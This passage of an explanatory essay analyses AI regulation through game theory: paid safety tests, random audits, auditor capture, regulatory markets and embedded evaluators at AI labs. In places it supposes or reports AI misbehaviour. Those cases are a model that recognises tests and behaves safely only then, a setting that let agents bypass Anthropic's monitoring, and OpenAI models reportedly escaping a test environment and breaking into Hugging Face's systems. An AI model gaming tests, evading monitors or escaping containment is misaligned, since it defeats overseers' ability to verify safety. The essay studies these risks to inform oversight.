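Developers may also not know whether their models are safe. A developer that shares the regulator's prior of 0.6 that its model is safe expects to pass with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, so it is willing to pay a fee of 2. If all developers are this uncertain, they all take the test, and society gets 3 per model, the same as with a free test.

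A higher fee can still sort developers by their beliefs. A developer that thinks its model is safe with probability *q* expects to earn 2 + 7*q*, so only developers with *q* above 0.4 will pay a fee of 4.8. A prior of 0.4 is also the lowest at which a pass raises the posterior to the approval threshold. If developers judge their own models accurately, this fee keeps out exactly the models that the regulator should refuse even after a pass. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) describes how a regulator can use incentives this way to do a Bayesian analysis without assuming a prior.

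Some developers know one aspect of their type but not another. For example, they may know how well a product works on average but not how much its results vary. Ramdas (2026), in *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters*, designs licences for this case and shows that simpler ones can reward misreporting. Under a common kind of licence, every developer with an effective product gains by exaggerating the effect. If developers may also state how variable their results are, those with ineffective products can profit by understating the variability. Under Ramdas's licences, developers do best by reporting the average honestly, whatever the variability.

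### Tests that differ from real use

Ramdas considers manipulated data arguably impossible to handle, and assumes that the regulator can verify the experiment. This is the most doubtful assumption for AI. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that developers can pass narrow tests with systems that are still capable of harm.

Suppose an unsafe model recognises half of its tests and behaves like a safe model on those. Its chance of passing rises from 0.2 to 0.55, so a fee of 2 no longer deters its developer and the regulator would have to charge at least 5.5. If the model recognises every test, it passes as often as a safe one, and no fee can deter only the unsafe developer. A regulator that still assumed a pass rate of 0.2 would make a worse mistake than one that charged no fee, because it would take the developer's willingness to pay as proof of safety.

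A provider can also change its service after the test. Velasevic and colleagues propose contracts that base payment on continuing tests, so that the provider does better with the promised model no matter when the customer leaves. Simpler contracts fail at this. If the customer pays for each success and leaves after the first one, the provider may earn more with a cheap model that needs several attempts. If the customer pays only for an unbroken run of successes and leaves after the first failure, the provider never gets paid and has no reason to use the better model. The proposed contracts protect customers who can judge the results themselves. When the harm falls on other people, the regulator must gather its own evidence by inspecting the released model after approval.

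## Random audits and penalties

A regulator that inspects every model spends much of its budget on safe ones. It can save money by accepting most developers' safety claims without checking them, auditing a few at random and penalising any false claim it finds. Economists call this an *inspection game*. If the regulator stops auditing once developers have become honest, the theory predicts that a heavier penalty will reduce the number of audits but not the rate of lying.

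### Audits in the base example

Suppose developers in the base example can claim that their models are safe, and the regulator allows a release unless an audit exposes the claim as false. An audit costs the regulator 2 and exposes a false claim with probability 0.8. A developer whose claim is exposed pays a penalty of 40 and can't release its model. A developer that admits its model is unsafe can't release it either, but pays no penalty.

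If the regulator audits a share *a* of claims, an unsafe developer that lies has a probability of 0.8*a* of losing its profit of 10 and paying 40. It can therefore expect

10 − 0.8*a* × (10 + 40) = 10 − 40*a*,

which is zero at an audit rate of 0.25. A regulator that commits itself to auditing slightly more than a quarter of claims deters all false ones. Society then gets its full-information payoff of 6, minus 0.3 for the audits.

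Once only safe developers claim to be safe, the regulator has a reason to break its commitment to audit, because each audit costs 2 and finds no false claims. But if unsafe developers expect the audits to stop, they will lie, and auditing becomes worth its cost again. Without commitment, the only equilibrium is therefore mixed: unsafe developers lie and the regulator audits, each with some probability.

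In that equilibrium, the regulator must be indifferent between auditing a claim and accepting it. Auditing a false claim prevents a loss of 30 with probability 0.8, so it is worth 24. The audit pays for itself when one claim in 12 is false, because 24 / 12 = 2. If a share *y* of unsafe developers lies, the false share of all claims is

0.4*y* / (0.6 + 0.4*y*),

which equals one in 12 when *y* is about 0.14. So about 14% of unsafe developers lie, and the regulator audits a quarter of claims, which leaves those developers indifferent between lying and admitting the truth.

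If the penalty rises to 90, a lying developer expects 10 − 80*a*, so an audit rate of 0.125 makes it indifferent between lying and being honest. If the regulator can't commit to an audit rate in advance, the rate of lying stays at 14%, because it depends on what an audit costs the regulator and how much harm it prevents, and the penalty affects neither.

| Regulator | Penalty | Audit rate | Unsafe developers that lie | Unsafe models released, per 100 models | Society's payoff per model |
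| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Committed | 40 | 25% | 0 | 0 | 5.70 |
| Committed | 90 | 12.5% | 0 | 0 | 5.85 |
| Not committed | 40 | 25% | 14% | 4.4 | 4.36 |
| Not committed | 90 | 12.5% | 14% | 4.9 | 4.36 |

Without commitment, the heavier penalty slightly increases the number of unsafe models that get through, because the regulator audits less and catches fewer lies. The money it saves on audits exactly offsets the extra harm.

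Cheaper audits reduce lying. If an audit cost 1 instead of 2, only about 6.5% of unsafe developers would lie. Larger penalties also reduce lying if the regulator counts fines as a gain, because exposing a lie is then worth more to the regulator. About 5.6% of unsafe developers would then lie at a penalty of 40, and 3.2% at a penalty of 90. Such a regulator would also profit from lies, which is one reason to consider auditors' incentives separately.

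A legislature could help the regulator commit to auditing by fixing the audit rate in law and giving audits their own budget. The regulator could also publish how many audits it carries out, so that developers would notice if it stopped. It should announce the rate but not which claims it will audit.

### When no audit rate is high enough

A committed regulator can apparently keep saving money by raising the penalty and auditing less, but only as long as developers can pay the penalty. If an unsafe developer can lose only 8 on top of its profit from the release, the regulator must audit 69% of claims to deter it from lying. If it can lose nothing beyond that profit, it still expects to gain 2 from lying when the regulator audits every claim, because one audit in five misses the lie and lets it keep the profit of 10. Auditing every claim deters the developer only if it can lose at least 2.5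 on top of its profit.

The required penalty also grows with the value of the release. If approval is worth 1,000, a penalty of 40 can't deter lying at any audit rate, and even a regulator that audits everyone would need a penalty of 250. Paid tests also become less effective when approval is very valuable, for the same reason.

Audits deter carelessness more easily than they deter lies about a finished model. In the earlier example, a developer can spend 2 before training to raise the chance of a safe model from 0.6 to 0.9. Suppose it can falsely claim to have taken this care, and the audits and penalty are the same as before. Skipping the care would save it only 2 but risk a loss of 50, so auditing 5% of claims is enough to deter it. Even a developer with no assets would take care if the regulator audited 25% of claims, because it would lose the release if caught. Society's payoff is 5.9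 at the 5% audit rate.

Commitment is even more important here. Stopping a careless release saves society only 6 on average, since most careless models still turn out safe. Without commitment, an audit is worthwhile only when at least about 42% of developers are careless. In one equilibrium, that many are, and society's payoff falls to 1.

### Costly verification and menus

The economic theory of such audits goes back to Robert Townsend's 1979 article *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*. In his model, an investor finances a project, only the entrepreneur sees how much it earns, and the investor can pay to check. If the checks can't be random, the best contract resembles a loan. The entrepreneur owes a fixed sum, and the investor checks only when the entrepreneur reports earning too little to pay it. Townsend also showed that random checks can improve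 on this contract.

The investor checks only the reports that an entrepreneur would gain by faking. A safety regulator can likewise audit only claims that a model is safe, since no developer in the example gains by falsely reporting that its model is dangerous.

The earlier example of a monopolist with hidden costs shows why Baron and Besanko combined a menu with audits. A low-cost firm could gain 12 by reporting high costs, and the best menu without audits gave consumers 20 out of a possible 25. Suppose an audit costs 2 and always reveals the firm's true cost.

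- If the firm can pay a penalty of 48, the regulator audits a quarter of high-cost reports. The expected penalty of 12 cancels the gain from lying, so the regulator no longer has to leave the low-cost firm a profit or distort the high-cost firm's price. Consumers get 24.75.
- If the firm can pay only 4, the regulator audits every high-cost report and still needs the menu. The low-cost firm's information rent falls from 8 to 4, and consumers get 21.

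Both theories assume that the auditor will stick to the plan, although when reports are honest, the auditor is tempted to stop auditing, as in the base example.

### How people behave in laboratory inspection games

Experiments suggest that penalties deter people more than the mixed equilibrium predicts. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) had 196 people play an inspection game for 30 rounds. Half could steal money from one another, gaining 5 while the victim lost 10. The others were inspectors, who could pay 5 to check one person and earned 10 if they caught a thief. Thieves who were caught lost 6 in half of the rounds and 25 in the rest.

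With these payoffs, theory predicts that people will steal half the time at either penalty and that the inspection rate will fall from 83% to 20% as the penalty rises. In the experiment, both theft and inspections fell. Inspectors checked less than predicted at the low penalty and more than predicted at the high one. The order of the penalties did not affect this conclusion, since half of the sessions began with the high one. Rauhut and Junker compared the results with computer simulations and concluded that people learned imperfectly from earlier rounds and made some decisions at random. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009), which appears to analyse the same experiment, adds that people learn only slowly in this game.

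The theory also predicts that larger rewards for inspectors will reduce crime without increasing inspections. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) tested this in a later experiment with 200 people and found that crime fell but inspections rose. People responded to the other side's incentives, as predicted, but also to their own.

In theory, rewarding honest developers can lead to more lying. Suppose the regulator in the base example pays a bonus of 1 to each developer that passes an audit. Auditing honest developers then costs more, so the regulator is willing to audit only when more claims are false, and the share of unsafe developers that lie rises from 14% to 20%. *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) tested this kind of prediction in the laboratory. Fines deterred misconduct, while bonuses had a much weaker effect than predicted. Nosenzo,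 Offerman and colleagues also found that, in a repeated game between employers and employees, sanctions and rewards reduced shirking equally well when the employer could use them only after an inspection.

A recent experiment found that heavier penalties can even go with more monitoring. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, put 675 people in groups of three. One person could take money meant for a charity, another set the penalty, and the third, the enforcer, paid for a chance of detection between 25% and 85%. Enforcers tended to choose a higher chance of detection when a person had deliberately set a high penalty, but not when a computer had drawn the penalty at random.

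The potential offenders saw the penalty but not the chance of detection, and on average they did not expect more monitoring when the penalty was higher. About a third expected more and another third expected less. They still took the money less often at higher penalties. If developers reason similarly, a regulator that increases its audits should announce the new rate, because developers won't infer it from a heavier penalty.

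None of these experiments involved AI companies. Participants played for small sums. A developer has lawyers and much more money at stake, so it may calculate its chances more carefully, but it also makes far fewer such decisions and has less opportunity to learn the audit rate from experience. The experiments are reasonable evidence that the penalty result isn't an exact forecast, but they don't show how strongly developers would respond.

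### Auditing the deletion of personal data

Two AI audit games from 2026 replace the choice between honesty and lying with a choice of how much effort to make. In *Governing AI Forgetting*, Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) study companies that must remove a person's data on request. Even after a company deletes the stored record, a model trained on it may still reflect the data. *Machine unlearning* reduces the data's influence without retraining the whole model, but it usually makes the model less accurate.

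In the game, the company chooses how thoroughly to unlearn. The number *ε* measures how much influence may remain, so a higher *ε* means weaker deletion and a more accurate model. The auditor runs *m* tests, and a single failure counts as non-compliance. The probability of catching the company is

1 − e^(−*mε*),

so weaker deletion is easier to detect. A company that fails must pay a fine and carry out the unlearning properly. The auditor gains from better deletion and also counts fines as revenue, unlike the regulator in the base example. Both sides know how much accuracy unlearning costs, but neither sees the other's choice before making its own.

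Lin and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium, in which the auditor always runs some tests and the company never ignores requests entirely. The auditor doesn't always run more tests as compliance gets worse. With a fine of 20 and a cost of 1 per test, their formula gives the following best responses for the auditor.

| Remaining influence, *ε* | Number of tests | Chance of catching the company |
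| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 6.9 | 50% |
| 0.14 | 7.4 | 64% |
| 0.50 | 4.6 | 90% |
| 1.00 | 3.0 | 95% |

When people request more deletions, thorough unlearning reduces the model's accuracy more, so the company unlearns less thoroughly. This makes the violation easier to detect, and if the fine is high enough, the auditor can run fewer tests and still catch the company more often. In the paper's simulations with a fine of 20, the auditor starts to run fewer tests once requests cover more than 4.5% of the training data.

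Lin and colleagues compare this prediction with practice in the European Union and China. Some EU countries increased their audits as requests grew. China, which they describe as having steeper fines and probably more requests, reduced required audits in 2025. They call the match qualitative, and it is weak evidence because the two places differ in many other ways that affect how often regulators audit.

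Higher fines improve deletion in this game, but in the simulations most of the improvement comes from the first small increases.

Lin and colleagues also find that the auditor always raises its own payoff by committing to a number of tests and announcing it first. But an auditor that cares mostly about revenue will announce fewer tests than it would otherwise run, and the company will then delete less thoroughly. Commitment therefore helps the people who asked for deletion only if the auditor gives enough weight to their interests.

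In simulations, announcing audits raised the auditor's payoff by up to 2,549% and the company's by up to 75%, compared with an auditor that ignores how the company will react. The first figure is probably so large mainly because the auditor's payoff in the comparison case was small. The cost of unlearning came from an experiment with a small model that recognises handwritten digits, so none of these numbers apply directly to frontier AI.

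### Audits that see some harms better than others

Audits can also protect the privacy of the people in the data. *Differential privacy* adds random noise to published statistics so they reveal very little about whether any one person's record was included. More noise gives more protection but makes the statistics less informative. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an auditor with a fixed *privacy budget*, which limits how much the statistics may reveal in total. The auditor must decide how to divide this budget among several kinds of harm. For example, the statistics might show how often a screening model wrongly flags members of different groups.

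The auditor also divides its capacity to investigate what the statistics show, and it announces both allocations in advance. The developer then decides how much effort to put into reducing each harm, based on the harm that the audit is likely to detect and on its own costs. It therefore works harder to reduce the harms that the audit detects well and neglects the others.

The auditor must choose an allocation that accounts for this reaction. Burnat and Davidson score each allocation by its *observability gap*. They multiply each remaining harm by its importance to society and by how far the audit falls short of observing it perfectly, then add the results. The gap is meant for comparing audit designs, and they caution against reading it as the expected amount of undetected harm.

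In the worked example, three harms each have a size of 1 before the developer acts, and the first matters three times as much to society as either of the others.

| | Equal allocation | Allocation favouring the first harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of investigations | 1/3 each | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Privacy budget | 1 each | 2.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
| Harm remaining | 0.84 each | 0.69, 0.95, 0.95 |
| Harm weighted by importance | 4.19 | 3.97 |
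| Observability gap | 3.31 | 2.74 |

The second allocation reduces the gap by 17%. The developer works harder to reduce the first harm and does almost nothing about the other two, so the unweighted total of the three harms rises from 2.51 to 2.59. Whether this is an improvement depends on the weights. If the auditor has underestimated how much the two minor harms matter, it has encouraged the developer to neglect them.

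Burnat and Davidson show that auditing the largest harms most isn't always best. In their counterexample, two harms are equally large and important, but noise obscures one more than the other. Moving some of the privacy budget to the more obscured harm reduces the gap.

Strategic Private Audit Design is a procedure for finding better allocations. It starts with any allocation and calculates how the developer would respond. It then calculates how small changes in each investigation share and each part of the privacy budget would affect the gap, accounting for the developer's reaction, and adjusts the allocation in the direction that reduces the gap most. It repeats these steps until the changes become negligible. The result may not be the best possible allocation, because a very different starting point might lead to a better one.

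In simulations with all but the tightest privacy budget, the procedure reduced the gap by 5–14% compared with an equal allocation when all harms mattered equally, and by 20–44% when some mattered more. In the second case, it also did 13–20% better than allocating resources by importance alone, because it anticipated the developer's response. At the tightest privacy budget, the methods performed about equally well, probably because the statistics were too noisy for any allocation to help much.

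These results come from invented data and a single set of assumptions about costs. A trusted party must also add the noise, because a developer that controlled it could use it to hide anything. Burnat and Davidson do not claim that anyone already audits AI this way, and they leave open whether real developers would shift their effort as developers in the game do. Even without privacy protection, an audit that measures offensive language well but measures help with cyberattacks badly gives a developer the same reason to concentrate on offensive language.

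### Wrongful findings

The base example assumes that audits never accuse a safe developer. If they instead accuse 5% of the safe developers they audit, then at the original penalty of 40 and audit rate of 25%, one safe developer in 80 loses 50, for an average loss of 0.625 across all safe developers. At a penalty of 90, the audit rate is half as high, and one in 160 loses 100. The average loss is the same, but a small firm may not survive a loss of 100 and may stay out of the market to avoid the risk.

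As with paid tests, the regulator must commit to acting on bad results. If the threat of audits deters every unsafe developer, all bad results are mistakes, and courts and the public may find it hard to accept penalties for them.

When the regulator cannot commit to an audit policy in advance, audit errors make lying more common. An audit is less attractive if it may block a safe model, so the regulator tolerates more false claims before it audits. With a 5% error rate, the share of unsafe developers that lie rises from 14% to 17%, and about 35% of adverse findings are wrong. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, similarly find that misconduct in a game for training language models becomes more common when false alarms reduce the auditor's payoff more.

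Heavier penalties can weaken deterrence if they make the regulator less willing to punish. According to *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (2015), authorities that are unsure of the evidence may be less willing to punish when the fine is high. In the base example, suppose the regulator always blocks the release after an adverse finding but imposes the penalty of 90 only 40% of the time. A developer caught lying then loses 10 + 0.4 × 90 = 46 on average, less than the 50 it would lose if the regulator always imposed a penalty of 40.

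A second audit after each adverse finding can protect safe developers from wrongful punishment. If the two audits make independent errors and the regulator punishes only when both find against the developer, the chance that an audited safe developer is punished falls from 5% to 0.25%. The chance of exposing a lie also falls, from 80% to 64%, so a committed regulator has to audit 31% of claims instead of 25%. The average loss to a safe developer still drops from 0.625 to 0.04. However, if both auditors use the same flawed test, the second will tend to repeat the first one's mistake.

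When a model must pass every test, each added test makes a compliant company more likely to fail. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, a company that has deleted everything it should will fail at least one of seven independent tests about 30% of the time. The main analysis by Lin and colleagues sets false alarms aside, so its results on the number of tests are of little use for judging fairness to compliant companies.

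### Models that change after the audit

Because a developer can replace its model after an audit, the regulator needs to keep auditing at times the developer can't predict.

Suppose an unsafe update would earn the developer an extra 1 each month. If the regulator catches it, the developer loses that month's gain and pays 40. The update isn't worthwhile if the monthly audit rate is at least

1 / (0.8 × 41) = 3%.

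Over ten months, this comes to about 0.3 audits per model, slightly more than the 0.25 the regulator needed before release. Continuing audits can therefore be practical, but they deter the update only if the regulator tests the version customers use. If the developer can give auditors a different version, or the model behaves better when it recognises a test, the chance of exposure falls below 0.8 and the regulator must audit more often.

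An update can also make a model unsafe without its developer noticing. A penalty for false claims would not apply, because the developer's original claim was true at the time. The regulator could require a new claim after every major update, along with evidence that the developer had tested the change.

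## Paying and choosing the auditors

Random audits deter false claims only if the auditor looks carefully and reports what it finds. In the inspection game, the regulator audits developers itself, but a regulator with few experts has to rely on outside auditors. These auditors may want to save effort or please the firm that pays them, so the auditor becomes a third player with its own payoffs.

### An auditor that depends on its client

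Suppose each developer in the base example must hire an auditor for a fee of 3. A careful audit always shows whether the model is safe, but the effort lowers the auditor's payoff by 1. The developer rehires the auditor only after a report of "safe", and this future work is worth 5 to the auditor.

| What the auditor does | Payoff if the model is safe | Payoff if the model is unsafe | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
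| Investigates and reports the truth | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Investigates and always reports "safe" | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Reports "safe" without investigating | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The auditor does best by reporting "safe" without examining the model. Safe and unsafe models then get the same report, so the regulator's posterior stays at the prior of 0.6. A regulator that understands this refuses every model, as it would without audits, but one that believes the reports approves every model, and society loses 6 per model. An auditor that serves its client's interests in this way is *captured*.

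The usual defence of client-paid auditing is that auditors must protect their reputations. If the regulator trusted only auditors known to be strict, safe developers would hire them and lenient auditors would lose their business. This works when mistakes come to light quickly, but an unsafe model may cause no visible harm for years, and during that time the regulator can't tell strict auditors from lenient ones.

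Now suppose the regulator assigns the auditors and pays them from a common fund, so that future work no longer depends on the result. An honest audit yields 7 whatever it finds, but reporting "safe" without investigating still yields 8. The auditor no longer has a reason to please the developer, but it can still save effort. The regulator therefore also has to repeat a random share *b* of the audits. If an auditor caught in a false report loses its fee and its future work, which are worth 8 together, one that never investigates expects

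8 − 0.4 × *b* × 8 = 8 − 3.2*b*.

This is less than 7 once the regulator repeats more than 31% of audits. If developers still chose their auditors, an honest auditor would average only 5, and the regulator would have to repeat 94%. Central assignment lets the regulator repeat far fewer audits. The regulator must also repeat some audits that found a model unsafe. Otherwise, a lazy auditor could fail every model without risk. The regulator needs the same commitment as in the inspection game, because it has to keep checking auditors even after they become honest.

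### Regulatory markets

In 2019, Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed *regulatory markets*, which would give private inspectors a larger role. The government would set targets for outcomes and license private regulators to meet them. AI firms would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, but could choose which. A private regulator could demand audits, impose fines or revoke a firm's permission to operate. Clark and Hadfield hoped that competition would lead private regulators to find better and cheaper ways of testing AI than a government agency could.

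The problem in the payoff table returns because firms choose their regulator. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) expect AI companies to pay more to regulators they think will judge them favourably. The government therefore has to give private regulators a reason to be careful, and the paper compares two ways of paying them.

In the paper's game, the regulator moves first. It can be careful, which costs it 1 and gives it a 60% chance of catching an unsafe firm, or careless, which costs nothing but gives it no chance of catching one. Two rival firms see this choice and then race to bring a new AI capability to market. In the main example, a firm that skips safety works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but has a 60% chance of a disaster that makes it lose the prize. If the regulator catches it, it must slow to half the speed of a safe firm. With a prize worth 100 per unit of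 time and a safety cost of 1, the firms' payoffs are roughly as follows.

| Firm's choice | Careless regulator, safe rival | Careless regulator, unsafe rival | Careful regulator, safe rival | Careful regulator, unsafe rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 49 | −1 | 49 | 39 |
| Unsafe | 60 | 30 | 44 | 19 |

When the regulator is careless, each firm does better by skipping safety whatever its rival does, even though each would get 49 if both were safe and only 30 if both skipped it. Each firm does better by being safe when the regulator is careful.

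Bova and colleagues use the term *dilemma zone* for the range of disaster risks in which firms skip safety even though they would be jointly better off if both chose it. At this speed advantage, the zone runs from about 35% to 79%. At lower risks the two firms are jointly better off if both rush, and at higher risks they tend to choose safety without a regulator.

### Bounties and vigilance payments

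The government could pay a bounty for each unsafe firm that a regulator catches, which looks efficient because the government pays only for results. Alternatively, it could make what the paper calls a *vigilant* payment to every regulator, and take the money back if it finds an unsafe firm that the regulator missed. The next table gives a regulator's payoff under each scheme when the payment is 1.2.

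| How firms behave | Bounty, careful regulator | Bounty, careless regulator | Vigilance payment, careful regulator | Vigilance payment, careless regulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a careful regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row describes firms in the dilemma zone. A careful regulator deters them, so it catches nobody, earns no bounty and loses the 1 it spent on being careful. Raising the bounty does not help, because the regulator still has no violations to report. If firms were all unsafe, a bounty above about 1.7 would make being careful profitable, but only until firms noticed and became safe. Regulators would then stop being careful, and firms would go back to skipping safety.

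Bova and colleagues add that a bounty tempts regulators to exaggerate or invent violations. They warn that a reputation system can do the same if it gives the highest ratings to regulators that expose the most misconduct. An AI evaluator whose funding depended on alarming findings would face a similar temptation.

With the vigilance payment, a careful regulator is paid for deterrence even when there is nothing to catch. Let *r*ₕ and *r*ₗ be the profits of a careful and a careless regulator before the payment *g*, and let *p*ₗ be the chance that a careless regulator catches an unsafe firm. The careful regulator does better if

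*g* > (*r*ₗ − *r*ₕ) / (1 − *p*ₗ²).

The square appears because a regulator with two unsafe firms keeps the payment only if it catches both. In the example, careless regulators catch no unsafe firms, so the payment has to exceed 1, the extra cost of care. If careless regulators caught half of all unsafe firms, the payment would have to exceed 1.33.

The payment also works only if careful regulation changes what firms do. If firms would skip safety anyway, a careful regulator catches both firms only 36% of the time, and the payment would have to be about 2.8 to make care worthwhile. If firms have become safe out of habit, a careless regulator earns 1.2 and a careful one 0.2, so regulators grow complacent. In the paper's simulations of 50 regulators and 50 firms that tend to copy their more successful peers, many regulators in the dilemma zone became careful, but some stayed careless because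 of this complacency.

Bova and colleagues prefer such a market to direct government regulation. In their simulations, a government regulator with the same 0.6 detection rate ended unsafe conduct throughout the dilemma zone, but it also slowed firms at low levels of risk, where they were jointly better off rushing. Private regulators mostly stopped investing at those levels. This comparison depends on the paper's measure of welfare, which in its main version is the sum of the firms' own payoffs. Bova and colleagues find that when harm to outsiders is large, excessive regulation is no longer an important concern. Most of the market's advantage over a government regulator then disappears. In the base example, all the harm falls on outsiders.

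A second difficulty is that the government must discover the failures that private regulators miss. In the game, it always does. If it found only half of them, a careless regulator would keep the payment half the time, and the payment would have to be above 2 instead of 1. A payment of 1.2 works only if the government finds at least 83% of failures. Bova and colleagues accept that their scheme needs a government that can monitor AI companies independently, and they see private regulators as adding to that capacity. Finding failures after an accident may be easier than preventing them, which would make the government's task lighter than the regulators'.

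### When the audit measures the wrong harms

An honest and careful auditor can still do damage if it measures the wrong things. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) studies this through a story about a village and two genies. One genie represents an AI system that seeks its users' approval and ignores harm to others. The other represents a system that scores every possible action for harm, including doing nothing, and picks the one with the lowest score. The second system audits itself, so the game has no hired auditor or separate regulator. Lewis-Sandy examines which system users will adopt and whether the community gains.

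Users compare experiences and sometimes switch systems. Under the paper's assumptions, the audited system very probably takes over if its share of users is above a tipping point, and the community drifts back to the approval-seeking system if it is below. If the tipping point is 40%, the community also needs more than 1 / (0.5 − 0.4) = 10 members who form independent opinions. In a very large community, however, the switch takes so long that shared resources run out first.

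Adoption does not guarantee that the community benefits. Suppose the audit counts only deceit, while the community cares equally about deceit and greed. An action that reduces harm from deceit by 1 and increases harm from greed by 2 improves the audit score by 1 but leaves the community worse off by 1. Users reject the audited system if it is not especially useful to them individually, which makes the failure obvious, but they adopt it anyway if it is much more useful to them than its rival. Once everyone has adopted it, nobody can compare it with an alternative, and the game has no mechanism for correcting the mistake.

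These theorems describe a hypothetical community and use no data on real users, but they suggest a limit to regulatory markets. The popularity of an audited product is weak evidence that the audit covers the harms that matter, particularly when those harms appear slowly or fall on people who don't use the product. The government would have to keep checking its targets as well as the regulators who enforce them.

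### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' pay comes from a two-year field experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). The state already required highly polluting plants to have an annual environmental audit, and the plants chose and paid their own auditors.

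The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, they made several changes together:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the pollution measurements soon after the auditors' visits. These are called back-checks.
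- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but back-checks found that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so incompetence can't explain the false readings.

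Emissions from plants in the new system also fell by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with the other group, mainly because the worst polluters cut back. The regulator reserved its heaviest penalties for extreme violations, so those plants had the most to lose from an honest report.

The experiment supports the payoff table's main predictions that auditors paid by their clients report what the clients want and that different terms can make the same auditors honest. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. The table implies that central payment without back-checks would have left auditors free to invent readings.

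How much of this applies to AI depends mostly on whether regulators can back-check the audits. An engineer can remeasure the same chimney and compare the result with a numerical limit. AI evaluators have no agreed measure for most serious risks, and two careful teams may reach different conclusions about whether a model is deceptive. A regulator could still back-check narrower claims, such as a test score, a count of past incidents or whether a monitoring system flags a planted violation.

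Random assignment is also harder in AI. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors, while only a few organisations can evaluate frontier models and only a few companies build them. An auditor assigned at random would still audit the same developers repeatedly. Finally, Gujarat's plants changed their behaviour because the regulator could punish them, so an honest report on an AI developer will have less effect if nobody has the power to act on it.

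### Embedded evaluators

AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators work inside their offices, with access to internal systems, documents and staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two trials. In March 2026, one employee of the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting could make agents' activity bypass the monitoring, a flaw it considered very hard to notice without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. In July and August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI after the company's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

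The second trial shows how much a developer's terms can limit an audit. The evaluators could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the engagement.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to host embedded evaluators permanently, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-level access. Anthropic was the first to announce an arrangement. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information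 or the model's architecture. Anthropic is developing three levels of access.

| Level | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | A narrowly defined investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level | METR |

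At the second and third levels, evaluators may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. These terms followed a disagreement, with Reuters reporting days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will carry out two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. According to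 Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors.

Critics think this is less than Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have very narrow access and can't read employees' internal messages to one another. Only two of the four organisations appear to be allowed to talk to staff. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The blogger Mowshowitz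 (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the four organisations good choices and welcomes the programme, but concludes that it falls short of employee-level access.

### Who can choose and dismiss the evaluators

Both companies choose their own evaluators, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system, but money may influence these evaluators less. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it accepts free model access and computing credits. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, is a commercial consulting firm that could hope to win other business from an AI company.

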